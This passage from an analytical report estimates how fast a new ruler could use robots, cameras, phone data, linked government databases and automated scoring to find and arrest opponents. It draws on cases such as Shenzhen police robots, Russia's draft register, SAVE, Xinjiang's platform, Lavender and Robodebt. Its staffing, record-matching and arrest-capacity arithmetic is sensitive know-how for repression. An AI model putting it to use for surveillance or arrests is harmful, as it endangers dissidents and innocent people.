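Robots also have to be able to work in the conditions where they are deployed. Foundation, a robotics company in San Francisco, wants to sell its Phantom humanoid for surveillance of the US border with Mexico, though the Department of Homeland Security said in August that it had no agreements, pilots or active contracts with the company. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) reports that the current model isn't weatherproof, but Foundation promises a waterproof version. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that even the best humanoids have short battery lives and serious trouble with movement and dexterity.

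A robot on patrol needs a connection to its human commanders. In July 2026, police in Bantian, an area of Shenzhen in southern China, opened a "robot police post". *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同* (解 and 全, 2026) lists its equipment as humanoids, wheeled and four-legged robots, drones, driverless patrol vehicles, smart glasses and smart police cars, but doesn't give the number of each. Commanders watch live video on a large screen and send out machines and human officers through the same dispatch system. If the link fails, a robot may be able to finish its route, but nobody can see what it films or give it new orders. A ruler might cause such a failure himself. Governments facing mass protests often shut down mobile internet, which would also disconnect robots that depend on the public network. A separate police network avoids this, but it takes time to build.

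Maps cause a similar problem. The Bantian drones fly set routes, and a ground robot needs to know which pavements and stairs it can use. If a barricade or burnt-out bus makes the map wrong, the robot has to find a way round or an operator has to steer it. This is most likely to happen during the unrest that the robot is there to control.

Some robots also need a connection to local equipment. Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* describes one that has directed morning rush-hour traffic at a Bantian junction since 6 March 2026. It gestures in time with the traffic lights, and if its gestures got out of sync with them, it would wave cars into crossing traffic. Engineers have to set up and test the connection to the lights at each junction.

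### Operators, mechanics and replacements

Spot can inspect equipment on its own, but when police use it, a human operator steers it from a tablet and watches the video. If every robot needs one operator, a robot police force saves no staff. The example country's 667,000 machines on duty would need 667,000 operators at a time, or two million over three shifts, which is the number of enforcers the machines were meant to replace.

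| Machines per operator | Operators needed over three shifts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 |

Better AI could let a regime run its machines with far fewer operators, because the number needed depends mainly on how often a machine needs a human decision. Operators are also easier to control than street police, since they work in a few buildings, the software can record everything they do, and they never face a crowd in person. But if only 20,000 people run the whole force, a strike or mutiny among a few thousand of them could disable much of it.

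The machines also wear out and get damaged. The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts* reports that a Massachusetts police force's Spot robot, Roscoe, was shot several times during a standoff in 2024. The force owns two, which cost about $250,000 each with add-ons. If a ruler had a million robots and lost a fifth of them each year (another invented figure), he would need 200,000 annual replacements. That is about four times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026, though a small share of what factories might produce by 2030.

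Shenzhen gives a rough idea of how long this takes. EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025) shows a humanoid 1.38 metres tall walking with a police officer in February 2025. The Bantian post opened about 17 months later, and in September 2026 NDTV Profit described a humanoid of the same height there, still patrolling with officers. Shenzhen is rich and home to some of the robots' makers, but nobody there was in a hurry. A frightened ruler would also accept more accidents, so the 17 months are weak evidence of how fast he could move.

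### How well camera networks hold up

Cameras are a better test of reliability than robots, because governments have run large networks of them for decades. Fortune (2026) reports that fixed surveillance towers on the US border with Mexico, which use video, infrared and radar, have a range of about 8 miles, and that a growing number of towers scan the area automatically and alert agents to anything suspicious.

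Building such a network took far longer than planned. The government hired Boeing in 2006 to build a "virtual fence" of sensor towers and cancelled the project in January 2011, after spending about $1 billion to cover 53 miles of Arizona. Newer towers run on solar power and can be moved, so they don't need cables laid. The border agency tested the first four in 2018 and planned to have 200 by 2022. Much of that time probably went to budgets and contracts rather than putting up towers.

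Cameras also have to be kept working. In October 2024 NBC News reported that, according to an internal Border Patrol memo, roughly 150 of the 500 cameras (30%) in the agency's main network of video towers were out of service. The effect of such failures depends on how much the cameras overlap. If 30% fail at random, somebody who walks past three cameras has only a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of finding all three out of service, compared with 30% in a desert valley with a single camera. A city network can therefore tolerate many faults, unless they cluster because one cable or one repair contractor served a whole district.

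People also attack cameras. In 2023, opponents of London's £12.50 daily charge on polluting vehicles damaged or stole hundreds of the cameras used to enforce it. A dictator's cameras might provoke more anger, but he could also punish vandals much more harshly.

### What machines did in 2026 and what they left to people

Enforcement consists of several different jobs, and machines have got much further with some than with others.

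| Job | What machines did in 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Patrolled streets and borders, sent video, raised alerts | Decided which alerts mattered |
| Identifying | Picked out traffic offences | Confirmed who somebody was and acted on it |
| Deterring | Whistled, gestured and gave spoken warnings | Made the threat of punishment real |
| Entering buildings | Climbed stairs and looked around first | Searched rooms and seized evidence |
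| Detaining | Helped to corner a suspect | Made the arrest |
| Guarding | Patrolled public places | Guarded prisoners |
| Transporting | Drove patrol routes without a driver | Moved prisoners |

Robots and sensors have advanced furthest in surveillance. In *从单一装备到“成建制战队”，深圳交警正式启用“机警战队”* (覃, 2026), Shenzhen's traffic police say their drones now cover almost all of two districts, Futian and Nanshan. The drones survey accidents, collect evidence of offences and direct drivers by loudspeaker. One type of ground robot finds illegally parked cars and tells their drivers to move. Elsewhere, alerts from machines still go to people. *Shanghai deploys robot dogs, drones for city patrols* (City News Service, 2025) describes a trial of six robot dogs and some drones that report to a control centre, which calls security guards or police.

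Robots do replace officers to some extent on traffic duty, although Chinese officials told NDTV Profit that the robots only assist them. Xinhua writes of "substituting technology for police manpower", and Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) reports that a robot there runs a junction with no traffic police on site. So a robot can replace an officer when the job is to stand in one place, repeat a few gestures and warn people who mostly obey anyway. The local government hopes to use robots at alcohol checkpoints and accident scenes later.

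Deterrence is harder to judge. A robot's warning works if people expect a fine or an officer to follow, so it depends on the human police behind it. The Bantian robots also attracted residents who wanted photographs. *Shenzhen's upgraded humanoid patrol robot hits the streets* (广州日报, 2026) reports that many residents stopped to watch in April when a larger humanoid, which can run and do spinning kicks, joined special police on a Shenzhen street. Some of this interest is novelty and will wear off. People may become more afraid of the robots after seeing one hurt somebody, or less afraid after seeing one fall over.

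Robots already go into buildings ahead of officers. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, partly for this. The ones ICE is buying will have a five-foot arm for looking on top of closets and bunk beds. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, police used a Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage and fired at officers. They then used tear gas and arrested him themselves. According to The Daily Beast, an official told NBC News that ICE's robots will not make arrests.

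Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, but it didn't tell NHPR what it would do to a customer who broke the rule. An expert quoted by FedScoop argues that the ban would be almost worthless during an actual abuse, when everything would depend on the operator's restraint and later legal action. A ruler who controls the courts would have little to fear from either the ban or a lawsuit. Arming a robot is also much easier than making one that can handcuff a struggling person without killing them, so a regime may be able to use robots to shoot people well before it can use them to make arrests.

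### What the drones in Ukraine show

The armies fighting in Ukraine have used far more unmanned machines than any police force has. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that about 90% of the drones Ukraine used in the first months of the war were destroyed, and that quadcopters lasted about three flights on average. By 2023, they estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In early 2025, they reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the stretch of front and the operators' skill.

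Using drones on a large scale has also required many people. A pilot usually works with someone who navigates or flies a second drone to watch the target, and another person who prepares the batteries and explosives. Crews also rely on drivers, instructors and workshops that modify the drones before use. One crew can send out many drones in a day, but each drone in the air typically occupies several people. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, partly to organise this work.

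Russia and Ukraine both adapt quickly. When jammers block the radio frequencies that drones use, engineers switch to others, and a new technique may work for only weeks or months. In 2024 Russia began to use large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't block. Ukrainian units were using their own within months.

Ukraine's loss rates are a poor guide to policing, since most civilians have no jammers or anti-aircraft guns. A police drone over a quiet city might last for years, but it would still need a crew, spare batteries and a repair shop, because the machines require these even when nobody attacks them. Civilians also adapt, with simpler means. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 hid their faces behind masks and umbrellas, pointed lasers at cameras and cut down lamp posts that they suspected were being used to spy on them. If part of the army joined the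 opposition and brought its jammers, the ruler's losses could rise toward Ukraine's.

The war is also a poor guide to making arrests, because an attack drone is meant to explode, while police usually need to bring back the suspect alive and the machine intact.

### The sensors people already own

Much of this delay may not apply to surveillance, because a new ruler inherits sensors that other people have already installed. Phone networks record which tower each phone connects to. Newer cars carry cameras and report their position, and shops and householders film the street. If the example country has 80 million mobile phones, the ruler starts with 80 million tracking devices that their owners maintain and pay for. He doesn't need to build any towers, but he does need the phone companies to hand over the data and his officials to link it to their own records.

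This seems largely right for locating most people. Phone tracking works less well against careful opponents, who can leave their phones at home, and it doesn't show what happens inside a room unless somebody hacks a device there. A ruler may want drones and cameras for those cases, but covering them is a much smaller job than covering a whole country.

Arrests still take people, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. Suppose the ruler of the example country wants to arrest 100,000 opponents in a month, and each arrest, including the journey to prison, takes four officers four hours. The arrests would take 1.6 million hours, or the full working month of 10,000 officers. Guarding the prisoners, with one guard on duty for every 20, would take another 15,000 officers across three shifts, not counting days off. The total is about 11% of the country's 230,000 police. If one officer in nine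 is willing, and the opponents don't fight back or hide, the ruler can do this without robots. If fewer are willing, no machine on sale in 2026 could make up the difference.

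## How long it takes to join government databases

A phone company's files show where a device is, but not whether its owner belongs to a banned party or works for the state. To learn that, the new ruler's officials have to link those files to the records of the police, the tax office, the border service and many other bodies. This work doesn't require building factories, so AI could probably speed it up a great deal. Governments that have tried it took from two weeks to more than a decade, depending largely on how they wanted to use the linked records.

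### From separate files to one record

The work has roughly seven steps:

1. Gain access. Someone has to order each agency to share its data, and the agency's technicians have to provide a copy or a connection.
2. Find out what each system holds. Old systems often have poor documentation, and perhaps only a retired clerk knows what "status 4" means.
3. Match the fields. One system stores a full name in a single box, while another splits it into three. One uses 03/04/1984 for 3 April and another for 4 March.
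4. Decide which records belong to one person.
5. Clean the data by removing duplicates and dead people and settling contradictions.
6. Connect the live systems, so that a change in one reaches the others. A one-off copy avoids this step but goes out of date as people move house and change phones.
7. Get staff to use the result. Border guards need a screen that shows it, some training, and a rule for what to do when it flags somebody.

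Deciding which records belong to one person is hard when the systems share no identity number. Suppose the police in the example country want a man who organised a strike, and a clerk has swapped two digits of his birth date:

| File | Name | Birth date | Town | Who it really is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police file | Daniel Moss | 12 March 1984 | not recorded | The organiser, born on 21 March |
| Population register | Daniel Moss | 21 March 1984 | Northport | The organiser |
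| Population register | Daniel Moss | 12 March 1984 | Southfield | A baker who has never been on strike |

A program that matches only identical names and dates links the police file to the baker and clears the organiser. Setting it to allow for swapped digits brings up both men, and someone still has to choose between them.

Statisticians usually score possible matches with a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, m is the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Agreement on the field adds log₂(m/u) points, and each point doubles the odds that the records match.

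Suppose 50,000 of the example country's 100 million people share a name, so u is 1 in 2,000. If 5% of names contain typing errors, agreement on the name is worth log₂(0.95 × 2,000), or 10.9 points. Agreement on birth date, with errors in 2% of records and about 29,000 possible dates, is worth 14.8 points, which brings the total to 25.7. Even odds of picking the right person out of 100 million require 26.6 points, so a match on both fields is more likely to be wrong than right. If only 500 people share the name, agreement on it is worth another 6.6 points, and a match on both fields is about 98% likely to be right.

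A common identity number makes most of this work unnecessary. That is a big advantage for a ruler in a country like China or Sweden, where every resident has one.

### What large government projects have cost

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost about as much as estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, and the average public-sector project 2.1 times. The averages are high because 495 projects, roughly one in ten, cost more than twice their estimates, and some cost far more, including one estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

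Among projects that cost more than double their estimate, the share that exceeded x times the estimate falls as (x/2)^−1.3. About 40% of them therefore exceed four times the estimate, and one in eight exceeds ten times. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found the same pattern for delays in a smaller set of projects. They attribute it to the way the parts of an IT system depend on each other, which lets a fault in one spread to the rest. Joining databases creates this kind of dependence. Actual overruns are probably worse, because the data exclude cancelled projects and the companies that volunteered data may be better run than most.

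If a ruler wants to join 20 systems and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of a serious overrun, the chance of at least one serious overrun is 88%. A single overrun delays him only if he needs all 20 systems.

Three well-known attempts to link records inside a single service went as follows:

| Project | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's National Programme for IT, from 2002 | £12.7 billion, with a shared record for every patient by 2010 | The government ended it in 2010–11 without the shared records, at a forecast cost of £9.8 billion |
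| FBI Virtual Case File, from about 2001 | Ready by the end of 2003 | The FBI scrapped it in March 2005, after spending $170 million |
| FBI Sentinel, its replacement | At most $425 million, ready in 2009 | Finished in 2012 for about $501 million |

The British figures come from Digital Health's *NPfIT to cost £10 billion* and the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement*. The National Programme for IT (NPfIT) cost less than its original estimate, but only because the government stopped before delivering the main product. According to UK Parliament's *NHS IT report* (2011), the programme had spent £2.7 billion on care records by 2011, when the chair of a parliamentary committee called the idea of one system for the whole health service unworkable.

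After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the FBI generous funding for a modern case system so that agents could share what they knew. Despite the urgency and the money, the project failed. The bureau had hired a single contractor on a rigid plan, according to Niskanen Center's *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*. Justice Department OIG's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Pre-Acquisition Planning* (2006), an inspector general's audit, lists poorly defined requirements among the causes. InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget* puts the true cost of the replacement, Sentinel, at $501 million, including two years of running costs that the FBI's own figure left out. Justice Department OIG found that in 2012 the bureau was still operating older systems it had intended to replace.

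Other American agencies have been slow too. *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, a July 2025 audit by Congress's watchdog, GAO, followed up on ten critical systems that GAO had singled out in 2019. Agencies had finished modernising three of them by February 2025, and the health department expected to finish its own in 2035. The 11 systems most in need of replacement in 2025 were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages such as COBOL, which fewer and fewer programmers know, and two had no modernisation plan. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying to modernise its health records since 2001 and is on its fourth attempt.

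Most of these agencies were replacing software that people depended on every day, so they had to keep the old version running in the meantime. A ruler looking for opponents mainly needs to read the data in the old systems, which is much easier than replacing them.

### Russia's conscription register

Russia had stronger reasons to hurry, because it needed soldiers for its war in Ukraine and men could avoid a paper summons, which officials had to hand over in person. The government wanted a single electronic register that would deliver summonses online and stop recipients from leaving the country. The bodies that supply its data include educational institutions and the Interior Ministry, and border guards check the register, according to *Electronic military register*, a report page from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

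Parliament passed the law in April 2023. The next day the digital minister warned that the register was unlikely to be ready for that autumn's draft (Meduza, *Russian digital development minister says registry of draft-eligible citizens won’t be launched*, 2023). The next target was autumn 2024, and a test website for three regions opened that September, a few days late and without an explanation (The Moscow Times, *Russia Test Launches Military Summons Website*, 2024). Within a week, the head of parliament's defence committee said the full launch had been moved to 1 January 2025 because the database still needed fine-tuning (The Moscow Times, *Russia Delays Launch of Digital Military Summons Until 2025, Lawmaker Says*, 2024).

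The register officially launched nationwide in May 2025, 25 months after the law passed. The first travel ban that EUAA cites as imposed through the register dates from September 2025. That autumn, Moscow and three other regions planned to use only digital summonses, and men who ignored one for 20 days faced driving bans and limits on loans, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Fall Draft to Use Digital-Only Summons in Moscow* (2025). At the end of December, experts were still debating how fully the register worked, according to Meduza's *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025).

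Russia has drafted men all year round since January 2026. In March a government decree required offices to copy every summons into the register, according to *Changes in Military Registration Rules in 2026*, a law firm's note. If that is right, some offices had probably not been doing so before.

More than two years is a long time for a wartime autocracy that faced no serious resistance from courts or parliament and already had a popular website for public services. This is probably the sceptics' best single piece of evidence on this point. But some of the delay may have been deliberate. Hundreds of thousands of men left Russia after the mobilisation of September 2022, and the government may not have wanted to frighten more into leaving. It also recruited many soldiers by paying volunteers large bonuses, which made the register less urgent.

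### China's separate systems

China's social credit policy has taken longer still. In 2014 the government published a plan to have the basic system in place by 2020. The courts keep a national blacklist of people who haven't paid what a judge ordered them to pay, ministries keep lists for the industries they regulate, and dozens of cities have run pilot schemes with their own rules. No single score exists for every citizen, though foreign reports often described one. In March 2025, more than four years after the deadline, the central leadership was still issuing measures to unify the rules and pool the records.

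Some parts do work across the country. People on the court blacklist can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, for example, because ticket sellers check the list. The check needs only one list, one identity number and a yes-or-no answer.

China has also moved much faster where it cared more about control. In 2016, police in Xinjiang began building a platform to pick out suspects. Leaked official documents show that it flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Social credit therefore seems to have progressed slowly because of loose goals and rival offices at least as much as technical difficulty.

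### A two-week link in the United States

The United States linked two of its largest collections of personal records much faster than either country's national project. SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is a set of Department of Homeland Security databases that agencies have used since the 1980s to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. Election officials used it only sparingly, according to MPR News (2025). In 2025 the department linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states submit their entire voter rolls at once, according to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The New Republic's *New DHS Tool to Check Voters’ Citizenship Status Is Already a Mess* quotes a senior immigration official boasting that it had taken only two weeks to get the tool running.

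Within a year, states had checked 60 million voter registrations and the system had flagged about 24,000 people as potential noncitizens, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026). Old software didn't prevent this, even though the Social Security Administration still hadn't finished modernising one of the ten critical systems on the 2019 watchdog list in February 2025.

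The errors came to light after the launch. ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026), an investigation with The Texas Tribune, found that the department had put the tool into use while it was still adding data. In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 voters, and more than half turned out to be citizens. A county employee had helped one of them register at his naturalisation ceremony. His case shows a common fault, in which one of the databases still lists a person's old status after they become a citizen. The department had to send corrections to at least five states.

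Some citizens born abroad to American parents don't appear in Homeland Security's databases at all unless they have applied for a certificate, according to Route Fifty's *DHS expanding citizenship system for voter verification, despite concerns about potential disenfranchisement* (2025). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the department lowered SAVE's target accuracy from 99% to 97%.

States left much of the data cleaning to the people whose records were in doubt. Texas gave 2,724 flagged people 30 days to prove their citizenship. In Utah, more than 4,000 people who didn't answer a letter received ballots for federal races only, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). A dictator could quickly do the same on a larger scale by cutting off everyone whose records conflict, leaving them the slower task of coming in with their papers.

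SAVE had several advantages that a search for opponents would lack. It checks one fact, whether someone is a citizen, which several agencies already record. Most Americans also have a Social Security number that helps to identify them. No government database has a reliable field for loyalty, so a ruler would have to infer it from incomplete evidence such as donations, travel and friendships.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

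For decades, undocumented old software seemed to be one of the hardest obstacles to joining government databases, but AI has recently made some kinds of program much easier to rewrite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an Anthropic model to translate Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The job took 11 days in May 2026 and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the AI translation roughly thirty times faster in calendar time.

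Sumner works for Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. But the new code is in use. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 of its files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for translation because its test suite makes more than a million checks. The suite worked with either language, so Sumner could see at each stage where the new program behaved differently from the old one. Even so, 19 known errors got through, all of which have since been fixed. One of them cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which wasn't enough for some real projects. Claude Code began using the new version about a month after the translation was finished, so going from working code to widespread use took longer than the rewrite.

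A tax system from the 1960s is unlikely to have tests like these. Programmers can partly replace them by giving the old and new versions the same inputs and comparing the outputs, and AI could do much of that work. If a ruler only wants to read the data, it is probably more useful to work out from the old code what each field means, which doesn't require a rewrite. Even a perfect translation of the code won't correct errors in the data, such as a wrong birth date.

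### Delays a ruler can order away

How much of this history applies to a dictator depends on what caused each delay:

| Cause of delay | Example | Could a ruler remove it by decree? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and privacy law | A judge blocked the expanded SAVE in June 2026, and the Supreme Court revived it in September | Yes, if he controls the courts |
| Procurement | The FBI's single contractor and rigid plan | Mostly, but he can still choose a bad design |
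| Rivalry between agencies | China's separate ministry and city lists | Partly |
| Undocumented systems | COBOL programs that few people understand | No, but AI can shorten the work |
| Wrong or missing records | New citizens whom SAVE flagged | No, somebody has to collect the facts |

Rivalry between agencies is hard to end, even when the ruler orders them to share data. An official who fears losing influence can comply by sending an old copy with no explanation of the codes it uses. The ruler may not want full integration either. Dictators often keep their security services separate so that no single one can overthrow them, and whoever ran a joint database would know a great deal about everybody, including the ruler's allies.

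If the existing records are bad, the ruler may have to make everyone register again in person. India issued its first biometric Aadhaar identity numbers in September 2010 and reached a billion in April 2016, an average of about half a million a day. At that rate, the example country could register its 100 million people in about 200 days. The ruler could speed this up by opening more offices, but he would also need scanners and clerks for them. The people he most wants to find would also have the most reason not to register.

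### Whether a crude list is enough

A new ruler may not need a complete database for his first arrests. Party membership rolls, the names of union officers and the signatures on a petition would give him thousands of opponents within days. Phone records could add the people who attended a particular protest. Technicians could copy these files without connecting any live systems. Twentieth-century security services made arrests with much less data.

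The list would contain many mistakes, and acting on them would use up police officers even if the ruler didn't care about innocent people. Suppose half the names are wrong, as in Boone County. To catch 100,000 real opponents, the ruler of the example country would have to arrest 200,000 people. On the earlier assumptions about arrests and guards, that would take 50,000 officers (about 22% of the police) instead of 25,000, before counting any new enemies the arrests make. He might well accept this, or settle for catching 50,000 real opponents with 25,000 officers.

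He can also start with the crude list while technicians join the other systems, so the slower work hardly delays his first wave of repression. Judging by SAVE, a rough copy of the main files might take a few weeks. A live system that imposes penalties automatically could take two years or more if Russia is a guide, though a ruler with better AI and fewer rival offices might need much less time.

Crude lists work worst inside the state. A ruler who dismisses the wrong tenth of his air traffic controllers or payroll clerks will soon notice the disruption, so he needs better information about state employees than about the public. But even a perfectly joined database might not help him find a disloyal general, because that general's salary, address and travel could look just like a loyal one's.

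## How targeting errors at scale can create new opponents

Ordinary opponents leave more traces in the records than a disloyal general does, but a ruler must search for them among the whole population, where even a small error rate produces a huge number of mistakes. Sceptics argue that these mistakes slow consolidation because the victims and their families may turn against a ruler they would otherwise have tolerated.

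### One per cent of a hundred million

Suppose 100,000 of the example country's 100 million people actively oppose the new ruler. He has a system that scores everyone and flags likely opponents. It correctly flags 90% of the real opponents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (the false positives).

The system flags 90,000 opponents and 999,000 other people (1% of 99.9 million). Only 8% of those on the list oppose the ruler, even though the system is right about 99% of the population. The general formula is:

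share of flagged people who are opponents = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of the population who are opponents (0.1%), s is the share of opponents the system catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Because b is so small, the result depends almost entirely on f. Catching every opponent instead of 90% would raise the share of people on the list who are opponents only from 8% to 9%. For half the people on the list to be opponents, the ruler would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%.

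| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Flagged people who are opponents | New opponents per mistake that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,000 | 8% | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 47% | 0.9 |
| 0.09% | about 90,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 90% | 9 |

The last column assumes that the ruler arrests everyone on the list, which removes 90,000 opponents. At a 1% error rate, he ends up with as many opponents as he had at the start if one wrongful arrest in eleven turns someone, perhaps the prisoner's brother, into an active opponent. At 0.01%, each wrongful arrest would have to create nine new opponents to have the same effect. The backlash argument is therefore very strong if the system is crude but weak if it is accurate.

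A crude list would also name more people than the police could arrest and guard in a month. On the earlier assumptions, 100,000 people would take 25,000 officers. All 1,089,000 people on the list would take about 272,000, but the country has only 230,000.

The regime could reduce these errors by checking the names before it acts on them. If this second check has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's mistakes, 81,000 opponents and about 10,000 others remain on the list, which is then 89% correct. If checking each name takes an officer four hours, the whole list takes 4.4 million hours, or a month's work for 27,000 officers. A delay of a month or two would do little to slow consolidation.

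But the second check has to use different evidence, because an officer who reads the phone records the software used will probably find the same man suspicious. The officers also have to do the work honestly, and the best-documented case of automated repression suggests that many won't.

### Quotas and faked checks in Xinjiang

The police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform and mostly flags Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), security specialists reverse-engineered a copy of the phone app that officials use to access it. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The platform also flags people who use more electricity than normal, and officials are told to look out for residents who often avoid using their front door. The researchers had no password,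 so they couldn't see how the central system weighs these signs. Sania and colleagues conclude from other investigations that simple rules determine who is detained, even though advanced technology collects the data.

Rules like these flag many harmless people, and officials did little to remove them from the list. Inkyfada's English translation of the leaked document, *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), records 24,412 people flagged in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, detained 706 as criminal suspects and put 2,096 under surveillance. They couldn't yet detain another 5,508. That leaves at most 419 people, under 2%, whom officials could have cleared. About ten million people live in the four prefectures concerned. At the same rate, the example country's system would flag some 240,000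 people a week.

The Chinese government calls the leaked papers "pure fabrication". Linguists and a specialist in classified Chinese documents examined the papers for ICIJ, the consortium of investigative journalists that obtained them, and judged them authentic.

A second leak, a spreadsheet of over 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the list, whose members the platform had apparently flagged. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of them, but accused none of this group of taking part in violence or planning it. About four in five of this group were detained because they were related to somebody else under suspicion. One woman on the list had received four calls from a foreign number, and her sister answered when Human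 Rights Watch called it.

The Aksu list contains only people whom officials detained, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for everyone the platform flagged. It is also unclear how many of these cases the government would regard as errors. Police had official written instructions to detain anyone whose loyalty they couldn't confirm, and officials who build a system for that purpose will accept the detention of innocent people.

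An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues at first arrested people for things such as spreading terrorist videos. Then his superiors set arrest quotas, and to fill them the officials arrested drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they thought lazy, and called them extremists. Later, exhausted by the number of checks, they asked a villager whether he had been working in the fields, typed in that he had, and left. A real opponent could have passed such a check as easily as anybody else.

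Better AI could have done those checks without getting tired, but it couldn't have prevented the arrests made to fill a quota, because the officials were following their superiors' orders.

### A reported error rate from Gaza

Governments seldom measure how often such systems are wrong and publish the results even less often. One of the few figures comes from Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza from late 2023 to mark suspected militants for bombing. AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces the source, a +972 Magazine investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked 37,000 people. Before relying on it, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. Officers then approved each target after about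 20 seconds, which they spent mainly confirming that the person was a man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this account. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants, that the "system" is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, compares the two versions. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, outsiders can't settle the matter unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

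If the reported figure is right, it shows how much a system's accuracy depends on the base rate. The 10% is the share of marked people who were not militants. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, in a territory of 2.3 million, so Lavender's false-positive rate, the share of non-militants it wrongly marked, was only about 0.16%. Nine in ten of the people it marked could be militants because militants made up more than 1% of the population. In the example country, only one person in a thousand is an opponent. A system with the same false-positive rate that caught 90% of opponents would wrongly flag about 163,000 people there, and only 36% of the people it flagged would be opponents.

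Even that may be optimistic, because Lavender could learn from the army's files on known militants, whereas a new ruler may have few confirmed examples of his opponents, especially as many hide their views. One source told +972 that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the system more likely to pick out civilians. Lavender could also mistake a man for a militant because he had the same name as one or used a militant's old phone.

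Pressure to produce numbers undermined the checks in Xinjiang, and it appears here too. A senior officer said that his superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days when targets ran short, the army lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target. The system then began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. A ruler in a hurry is likely to do the same, since lowering the threshold is the quickest way to add names to a list.

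### Errors that took years to undo

Welfare agencies have left much better records of their mistakes, because victims could complain and auditors could count the errors. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided unemployment fraud cases in Michigan. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these and found that 93% were wrong, according to Associated Press (2017).

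Many fraud determinations were wrong even when staff were involved. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. The agency overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 it reviewed, or 47.5%, compared with 93% of the fully automated cases. The two groups may have been different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed. By August 2017, two years after the automatic decisions had stopped, the state had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

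Most of the cases that staff had handled and the agency reversed were wrong because wages had been averaged. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) made the same mistake. Suppose a waiter earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, his income looks like A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so the automated system treats him as having worked while he claimed. The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) reports that in 2020 the government cancelled every debt it had calculated this way. A further settlement in September 2025 brought the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*.

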